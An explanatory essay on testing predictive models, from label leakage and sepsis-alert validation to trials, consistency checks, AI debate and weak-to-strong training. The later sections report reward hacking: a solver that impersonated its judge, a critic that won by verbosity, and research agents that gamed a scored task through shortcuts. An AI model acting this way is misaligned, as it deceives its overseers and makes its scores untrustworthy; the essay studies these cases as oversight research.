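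Speeding up one stage of a warehouse can overload the next. If a packing line speeds up from 800 parcels an hour to 1,000 but the loading dock can handle only 800, 200 parcels pile up every hour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) trains a model to prevent such backlogs by slowing the package-labeling lines when congestion builds up further along. The researchers tested it only on past logs and in simulations learned from them, so they have not yet shown that it would prevent backlogs in a working warehouse.

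## Testing a model when results can be observed

A practitioner can check whether a prediction was right without being able to make it. No cardiologist had described the slurred heartbeat in the Swedish electrocardiograms, but anyone with the death certificates could count how many of the flagged patients died suddenly. Forecasts can also prove well calibrated even if every doctor in the hospital would have disagreed with them.

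It is easy to count how often a model is right. It is harder to design the test so that only skill can produce a good score, and harder still to show that anyone benefits from using the model.

### Held-out data and leaked answers

The easiest test uses held-out data from the institution whose records trained the model. It shows whether the model has memorised its training cases instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. If researchers choose the held-out cases at random, the model has trained on other cases from the same months, so the test cannot show whether it will still work next year. Holding out the most recent cases is stricter. A lockbox like the Swedish team's, which keeps some cases unused until the model is final, guards against researchers repeatedly adjusting the model to fit the test data.

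None of these precautions prevents leakage, in which a model's inputs include information that nobody would have when making the prediction. The held-out cases contain the same information, so the model passes the test and then fails in use.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much label leakage can inflate a model's measured performance. The researchers trained models to predict which patients would die in a Boston hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 admissions. The AUC was about 0.97, higher than published models had achieved with far more information about each patient. But the hospital finalises those codes after the patient has left or died, and the most useful ones included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also used a code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye,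 which the researchers suspect doctors record mainly when a patient is in no danger.

The dataset's documentation warns against using the codes this way. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that used this dataset or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the same hospital stay, 37 still used the codes as inputs.

Leaks can be hard to spot because dates in records are unreliable. A laboratory may date a result from 9 a.m., when a nurse drew the blood, although no doctor could see it until noon. Hospitals also add the label "present on admission" after assigning the final codes. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time when the computer system stored each entry.

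*OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancers will stop responding to a drug, includes an automatic check for leaks of later information. The check prepares a model's inputs twice, once with the normal date filter and once after deleting every record dated after the moment of prediction. If the two versions differ, there is a leak. The paper reports that an early model had an AUC of 0.92 because two of its inputs included tumour samples taken around the time the cancer began growing again. Without the leak, the model did no better than chance, partly because nearly every patient's cancer eventually progressed, which left almost nothing to predict. After the researchers changed the question, the AUC among patients from a single source was 0.596, and the confidence interval still included 0.5, which is chance level.

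Other researchers have caught leaks in their own published work. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) replaces the results of an earlier intensive-care model whose inputs included each patient's total length of stay. AI agents that build clinical models can also introduce leaks, and *LeakBench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting them.

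Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion, like those that may explain Curiosity's early warnings of cancer, are a subtler problem because they can come before the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that deleting such orders from the inputs may not be enough, because doctors' actions can also determine the recorded start date of an illness. Even if researchers count only predictions made before the first sign of treatment, an unrecorded suspicion may have influenced which tests the doctor ordered.

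### External validation and Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model had this problem, which was discovered only after hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The model calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers who tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan found an AUC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for almost one in five patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated promptly in only 7% of sepsis cases.

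According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a different definition of sepsis and discarded scores the model gave after a doctor had intervened. The fall in AUC thus came at least partly from testing the model on a harder task, not only from moving it to a new hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that other external validations of the model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

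Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so most of its accuracy did not depend on those orders.

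Each health system had first adjusted the new model using its own past patients, so this was not external validation of an unchanged model. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied widely, with a score of 14 at one system and 37 at another. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. A model with a good AUC can still produce this many false alarms because only about 3% of the patients had sepsis.

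A model can also fail completely when researchers try it elsewhere. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used five trials of schizophrenia drugs to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50. It is the average of the share of patients in remission whom the model identified and the share of other patients whom it correctly ruled out.

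| How the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| On one trial after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Pooling data from four trials did not help. The patients may have differed too much between trials, or the data may have lacked important facts about their lives. The datasets were also small, with 1,513 patients in all, and a patient's response to a drug may be harder to predict than their next illness. Delphi-2M, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of histories, had an AUC only 0.02 lower in Denmark than in Britain. A good score at one institution therefore doesn't show how well a model will do at another, so someone has to test it there.

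### Cases where the model and the practitioner disagree

External validation shows that a model's patterns hold in another place, but not that the model predicts better than the people who work there. To test that, researchers need predictions from both on the same cases. Only the cases where the predictions differ can show which is more accurate.

Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question about 10,000 patients. They give the same answer for 9,500, so on those patients they are right or wrong together. They disagree about 500, and later events show that the model was right about 290 and the doctor about 210. If the two were equally good, each would win about 250. The number of wins would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 11.2. The model's 290 is 40 above an even split, so

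z = 40/11.2 ≈ 3.6

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries. The test did not require anyone to understand why the model disagreed with the doctor.

Overall accuracy would make the same result look trivial. If the model and the doctor were both right about 9,000 of the 9,500 patients they agreed on, the model's accuracy would be 92.9% and the doctor's 92.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a model that wins 58% of disagreements, researchers need about 300 disagreements. If the two disagree about 5% of the time, that requires roughly 6,000 patients, whereas the comparison of NYUTron with six physicians used 20 patients.

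A model that wins most of the disagreements can still be worse than the doctor in some ways. The doctor was right in 42% of them, so a hospital that always followed the model would make mistakes the doctor would have avoided. Some errors may also do more harm than others. If the model won mainly by avoiding needless tests and the doctor won mainly by catching heart attacks, patients might be safer with the doctor. And if the "doctor" is 50 doctors who each saw 200 patients, the result shows only that the model beats typical practice. To find out whether it beats the best of them, researchers should pick the best doctors using earlier cases and then compare them with the model on new ones. Otherwise, they may pick doctors who were merely lucky.

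#### When only the practitioner's choices have outcomes

Comparing a model with a doctor on the cases where they disagree can be inconclusive when the doctor's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if the doctor orders a test, and the doctor and the model disagree about 500 patients. For 300 of them, the doctor orders a test and the model predicts no blockage. The tests find no blockage in 180, so the model is right about 180 patients and the doctor about 120. For the other 200, the model predicts a blockage but the doctor sends the patient home, and nobody finds out who was right. The model could be right about anywhere from 180 to 380 of the 500 patients, so the hospital can't tell whether the model or the doctor is right more often.

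The 300 tested patients include none of the cases where the model might have caught something the doctor missed, so counting only them would not solve the problem. Random audits, comparisons of lenient and strict judges, and later records of untested patients can each supply some of the missing information.

Sometimes the practitioner's decision causes the outcome used to judge whether the practitioner or the model was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss coma patients in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. A model that had predicted recovery would appear wrong, even if the patient would have woken up. Collecting more such cases would not reveal the error, because the doctors would appear correct in each one.

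### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on live records and stores its predictions without showing them to anyone caring for the patients. Later results can't leak into its inputs because they don't exist yet. The model also can't influence the doctors, so researchers can compare its predictions with decisions the doctors made independently.

Testing on live data also reveals practical problems that may not show up in a tidy archive. For example, Epic's new sepsis model is unreliable in a patient's first hour until blood count results arrive. At the Michigan hospital, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and had no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them from the test.

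A silent trial is easiest before a hospital starts to rely on a model. Wong and colleagues say they would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts, so the new model sent alerts while the old one ran in the background. This may have favoured the new model, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted them to do both. The researchers point out that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch. That is reassuring, but alerts could have changed which patients were counted as having sepsis without changing how many were.

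Withholding the predictions from doctors also limits what the trial can show. Patients whom doctors do not test still have no test result, and nobody learns how doctors would use the predictions. If the model detects a dangerous illness that doctors have missed, its developers also face an ethical problem, because the trial's design requires them not to warn anyone.

### When predictions cause the outcomes they describe

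Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its accuracy no longer reliably shows its value. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that has been treating everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the better forecast.

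Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse forecast, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for those with slow-growing tumours but raises survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
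|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those with the better forecast | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive, but it would not show whether the change was good or bad. If a model predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack and doctors respond with drugs that cut the risk to 15%, its calibration also gets worse, even though patients benefited. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has not changed anyone's outcome. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed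 only where it made no difference. Their proof covers only a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example does not depend on this proof, though, and the same thing could happen with a model that uses thousands of features.

Retraining may make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that a hospital uses to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which excludes some patients who have had stem-cell transplants. As ECMO improves, it might save more of these patients, but the hospital's records will only show what happens to them without it, and most of them die. A new model trained on those records would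 still predict a low chance of survival, so the hospital would keep refusing them ECMO.

### Randomised trials

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is to let some practitioners use it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other practitioners' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups of patients at random, for instance by giving the model to some doctors and not others. A doctor who saw predictions for only half of their patients might start treating the rest differently too.

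A trial of this kind tests more than the model's judgment. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients in danger. Doctors have already noticed 70 of them, they respond to half of the alerts for the other 30, and their treatment saves one patient in five. The model then saves three lives. Without an effective treatment it would save nobody, however accurate it was. A mediocre model could save more than three if doctors had been neglecting an easy remedy.

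#### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. In one group, a model analysed each patient's electrocardiogram and alerted the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a relative reduction of 17% (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%). According to Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving*, none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had deaths as its main outcome.

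The benefit occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. This is consistent with the alerts directing attention to the right people, but the researchers could not say exactly how the alerts had prevented deaths. The trial also did not test a simpler warning, such as one based on age and blood pressure, which might have sent many of the same patients to intensive care. The trial is therefore good evidence that the alerts helped, but weaker evidence that the model detected something the physicians could not have worked out themselves.

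Detecting a disease more often does not always improve patients' health. Another randomised trial tested an electrocardiogram alert for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. With the alert, doctors diagnosed the condition more often, and those who were not heart specialists prescribed more drugs to prevent clots, but strokes and deaths did not differ significantly.

#### Breast screening in Sweden

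The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI system had been trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. It sent low-risk X-rays to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Earlier results showed that screening with AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

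The main question was how many women would be diagnosed with breast cancer in the two years after a clear screening result. Doctors call these interval cancers, and they are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

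| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI lowered the rate. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news release carried by ecancer, nonetheless presented the difference as a reduction that the AI had achieved. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. A screening programme can therefore use AI to save radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers, which is valuable where radiologists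 are scarce.

The higher share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be luck, but whether it benefits patients is uncertain. With AI, screening found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which makes a benefit more likely. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because cancers found early should be missing from their counts.

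The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, and at least one radiologist still read every X-ray. It does not show how the model would do alone or against the best radiologist.

#### What a trial of the sepsis model would need

Epic's new sepsis model was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether it saves lives. About one in ten of their sepsis patients died in hospital. By the sample-size rule used earlier, detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% would take about 13,800 sepsis patients in each group, and more if researchers assigned whole hospitals at random. That is nearly four times as many as the four health systems had in total, but several hundred hospitals could enroll that many within months.

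## Testing a model when no result arrives and no expert can judge

A sepsis trial could give an answer within months because patients recover or die within weeks. Other answers come too late to be useful, or never come. Suppose a model predicts that a drug taken at 40 will prevent dementia at 70. A trial that began now would end in about 2056, by which time doctors would probably have replaced both the drug and the model. Another model might classify data from a new kind of device as covered by an old privacy law, although no court has ruled on the question. A third might flag a chain of foreign partnerships as a way of hiding income, but an audit would be so expensive that the tax authority will never do one.

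An expert could not settle these questions. No doctor has watched patients take the drug for thirty years, lawyers disagree about the privacy law, and only the people who designed the partnerships may fully understand them. Researchers have proposed several tests that need neither an outcome nor an expert's verdict, but a wrong model can pass each of them.

### Looking for contradictions

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers contradict each other. For example, if a model gives a patient a 55% chance of being alive in 20 years and a 60% chance of being alive in 30, an evaluator can tell immediately that at least one number is wrong.

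Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general procedure. The tester starts with a rule of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

where P is a relation between questions and Q is a relation that must then hold between their true answers, whatever those are. The tester generates many sets of questions that satisfy P and searches for sets where the model's answers break Q.

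The researchers first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In the worst examples, turning the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. Even a beginner with no hope of beating the program could see that something was wrong. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

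Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 criminal suspects based on their records. They then made each record better or worse, for example by adding earlier crimes, and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse record.

They also tested a model trained to recognise violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed the decision in half of the cases where the model had found no violation. A tester who checks only random rewordings could therefore badly overestimate a model's consistency.

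Developers can also improve a model's score on one check without making it more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its two answers fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%. But large disagreements between its answers to differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Newer models may do better on all these checks, but passing them would not show that their answers are right. A model that refused bail to everyone would pass the bail test. More realistically, a model trained only on released defendants could underestimate everyone's risk, and its answers would still agree with one another.

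### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Debate does better than a single adviser when people are the judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 60.0% after a single adviser. The advantage was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was 4.7 percentage points and could have been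 due to chance.

The study also shows how risky a single persuasive adviser can be. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of these sessions. A doctor who asks a model to justify its own recommendation is in a similar position to these judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but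 a hospital would want much stronger evidence before prescribing a drug for thirty years. When judges answered a related question instead of the one debated, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

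*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved programming and logic problems, a second criticised the solution and a weaker model judged it. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it had no significant effect on the judge's overall performance. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. One critique brought most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Even if the rule holds, a hospital can test whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting errors only on questions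 whose answers it knows.

Debate can also keep a model from learning to fool its judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer were correct. Training the model to criticise solutions as well largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

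The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments it won almost every argument by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to fields where nobody can check the answers.

Adding more AI judges may do little to prevent wrong verdicts. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an automated judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

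Shared ignorance is just as dangerous among the debaters. If both learned about tax from the same audit files, neither will mention a form of evasion that no auditor has uncovered. In the dementia example, neither side can produce thirty-year results. The privacy question suits debate better, since courts already hear opposing arguments before they decide. Even there, a debate only shows which side persuaded one judge, and a court might agree with the other.

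### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Weak-to-strong training addresses the problem while the model is still learning. If experts' labels are unreliable, a developer needs to know whether a capable model trained on them will copy the mistakes or do better than the experts.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human experts. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They then calculated

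performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

where the student is the large model trained on the small one's labels and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions of its own. Results were much worse when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

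The student can do better than its supervisor partly because, like Goldberg's formulas, it doesn't have to reproduce random errors. GPT-4 had also learned a great deal from its original training text, so it only had to learn from the labels which knowledge to use. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their test too easy. The training text contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, but it would contain no examples of knowledge that no person has. A future model might also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's mistakes.

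If doctors consistently underestimate one group's risk, the student may learn that error as accurately as it learns anything else. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats the original study's warning that a strong model can imitate errors that are easy to learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's accuracy and calibration, which depend heavily on the supervisor's. It also concludes that training the student for too long on weak labels makes it fit the supervisor's errors.

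In 2026, AI agents improved on the earlier methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days.

The agents could do this because a server held the correct answers and returned a score for every attempt. Nobody could provide such scores for the dementia drug. Some agents looked for shortcuts. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but nobody could have told from the high score alone that the model had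 learned nothing from its supervisor.

### Teaching chess grandmasters what a program had learned

If people could learn the concepts a model uses, they could examine those concepts themselves. For example, cardiologists can now look for the slurred heartbeat that the Swedish model revealed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether experts can learn from a model when nobody can put the new idea into words (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

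AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Researchers looked for patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. To test whether a pattern was useful, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in example positions and trained it on those positions. They kept the pattern only if the earlier version got better at new positions of the same kind. They also dropped patterns that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

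Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining patterns. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles of the same kinds.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. One puzzle involved giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces with no immediate gain, which goes against what chess players normally learn. In an example from the study's earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but chose a different move in a similar puzzle afterwards.

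The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't rule out other explanations. The later puzzles may have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

Researchers could measure the gains in chess because each puzzle had a definite answer, the move AlphaZero chose. That standard was reasonable only because AlphaZero had already proved its strength by winning games. In the same experiment with a tax model and tax structures that nobody audits, inspectors might learn to agree with the model more often, but their scores would rise just as much if the model were wrong. Teaching helps test a model when people can check the lesson in another way, as researchers can by comparing slurred heartbeats with death certificates.

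### Showing the past patients behind a prediction

People can also examine a model's reasoning by looking at the cases it relies on. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) proposes that a medical model should return a group of similar past patients and their outcomes, instead of only a risk score. Zheng argues that doctors already reason this way, by recalling comparable patients and how they fared.

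Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of sudden kidney damage and lists 200 similar patients, 60 of whom developed it. The doctor sees that 100 of the 200 were taking a certain painkiller, and that 50 of those 100 had kidney damage, compared with only 10 of the other 100. This patient has never taken the painkiller, so 10% may be a better estimate, which the doctor could not have worked out from the 30% score alone.

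The list is useful only if the model picks the right patients. Zheng points out that the best comparison group depends on the question, so a 75-year-old taking diuretics may need to be compared with one group to predict kidney damage and another to predict heart failure. If the model doesn't account for something important, such as frailty, its list may look convincing but contain the wrong patients.

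Accurate records can also support a wrong conclusion. In the pneumonia example, a list of 200 patients with asthma would show only about 10 deaths, which might persuade a doctor to send the next such patient home. If the list also showed that 190 of them went to intensive care, the doctor might spot the mistake. But doctors can't see what the hospital never recorded. Zheng warns that a test is often missing because a doctor decided the patient didn't need it, and that a model trained on such records can carry that bias into the groups it selects.

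Zheng's paper sets out a design and hypotheses for others to test, so it doesn't yet show that doctors catch more errors when they see past patients' cases. The method also couldn't help much with the dementia drug, because nobody has taken it for thirty years.

### Trusting a model beyond the questions it was tested on

In practice, many people will trust a model on questions they can't check because it did well on similar questions that they could. This requires an assumption:

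P(outcome | prediction, checked) = P(outcome | prediction, unchecked)

If the model gives every case in two groups a 20% risk, about 20% of each group must actually have the outcome, whether or not anyone checks. This assumption fails in the bail example, where detained defendants were much riskier than released defendants with identical records.

The AI agents' discoveries carried over unevenly to other tasks, and nobody could have predicted the differences from the original score of 97% on chatbot preferences. Anthropic tried the two best methods for predicting those preferences on maths and programming. The first recovered 94% of the gap in maths but 47% in programming. The second recovered 75% in maths and made the model worse at programming. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the top methods to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish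 from chance.

The best way to test the assumption is to use cases that once couldn't be checked but now can. For the drug, researchers could train a model only on records from before 1996, have it forecast the thirty-year effects of treatments then in use, and compare the forecasts with what had happened by 2026. They should include many treatments and check whether accurate five-year forecasts went with accurate thirty-year ones. This test requires unusually old records, and a model that accurately forecast the effects of drugs used in 1996 might still be wrong about one that works differently.

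To test the model on the privacy law, a law firm could store the model's forecasts on hundreds of unsettled questions and score them as courts decide those questions. The questions that reach a court would not be typical, because people settle or drop many disputes. The score would also still measure agreement with judges.

A tax authority can test the assumption more directly by auditing a few cases it would normally leave alone. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 complicated structures a 20% chance of hiding income. If the authority audits 100 at random, it should find about 20 that do, with a standard error of 4. Finding 35 would show that the model's good record on ordinary returns had not carried over. If the authority found 20, that would be reassuring about the rest, provided the auditors could recognise hidden income. The audits would be expensive, but 100 would be enough to learn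 about all 2,000 structures.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

In mathematics, a person can be confident that a proof is correct without understanding it. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. The proof may have a million steps, and no mathematician has to follow them all. A model can't get a false theorem accepted, whether by mistake or by deception, unless the checker has a fault.

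Using a proof checker is a stricter test than the one Kenton and colleagues used, which compared only the final answers to maths problems. A model could reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, but a proof checker would reject the faulty step.

People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. If a mathematician wants a result about all whole numbers but writes a statement that covers only the even ones, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But reading the statement is usually far easier than reading the proof, and a mathematician can do it without understanding the proof.

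A proof checker can do this because a proof's validity depends only on what is written in it. Whether a drug prevents dementia depends on what happens in people's brains, which can't be derived from axioms. The privacy question depends on how judges will interpret words the legislature wrote before the device existed. Tax questions are more like proofs, because a program can check that the tax on a chain of partnerships follows from the declared figures and the statutory rates. But it can't check whether the figures are true or whether a court would treat the partnerships as a sham.
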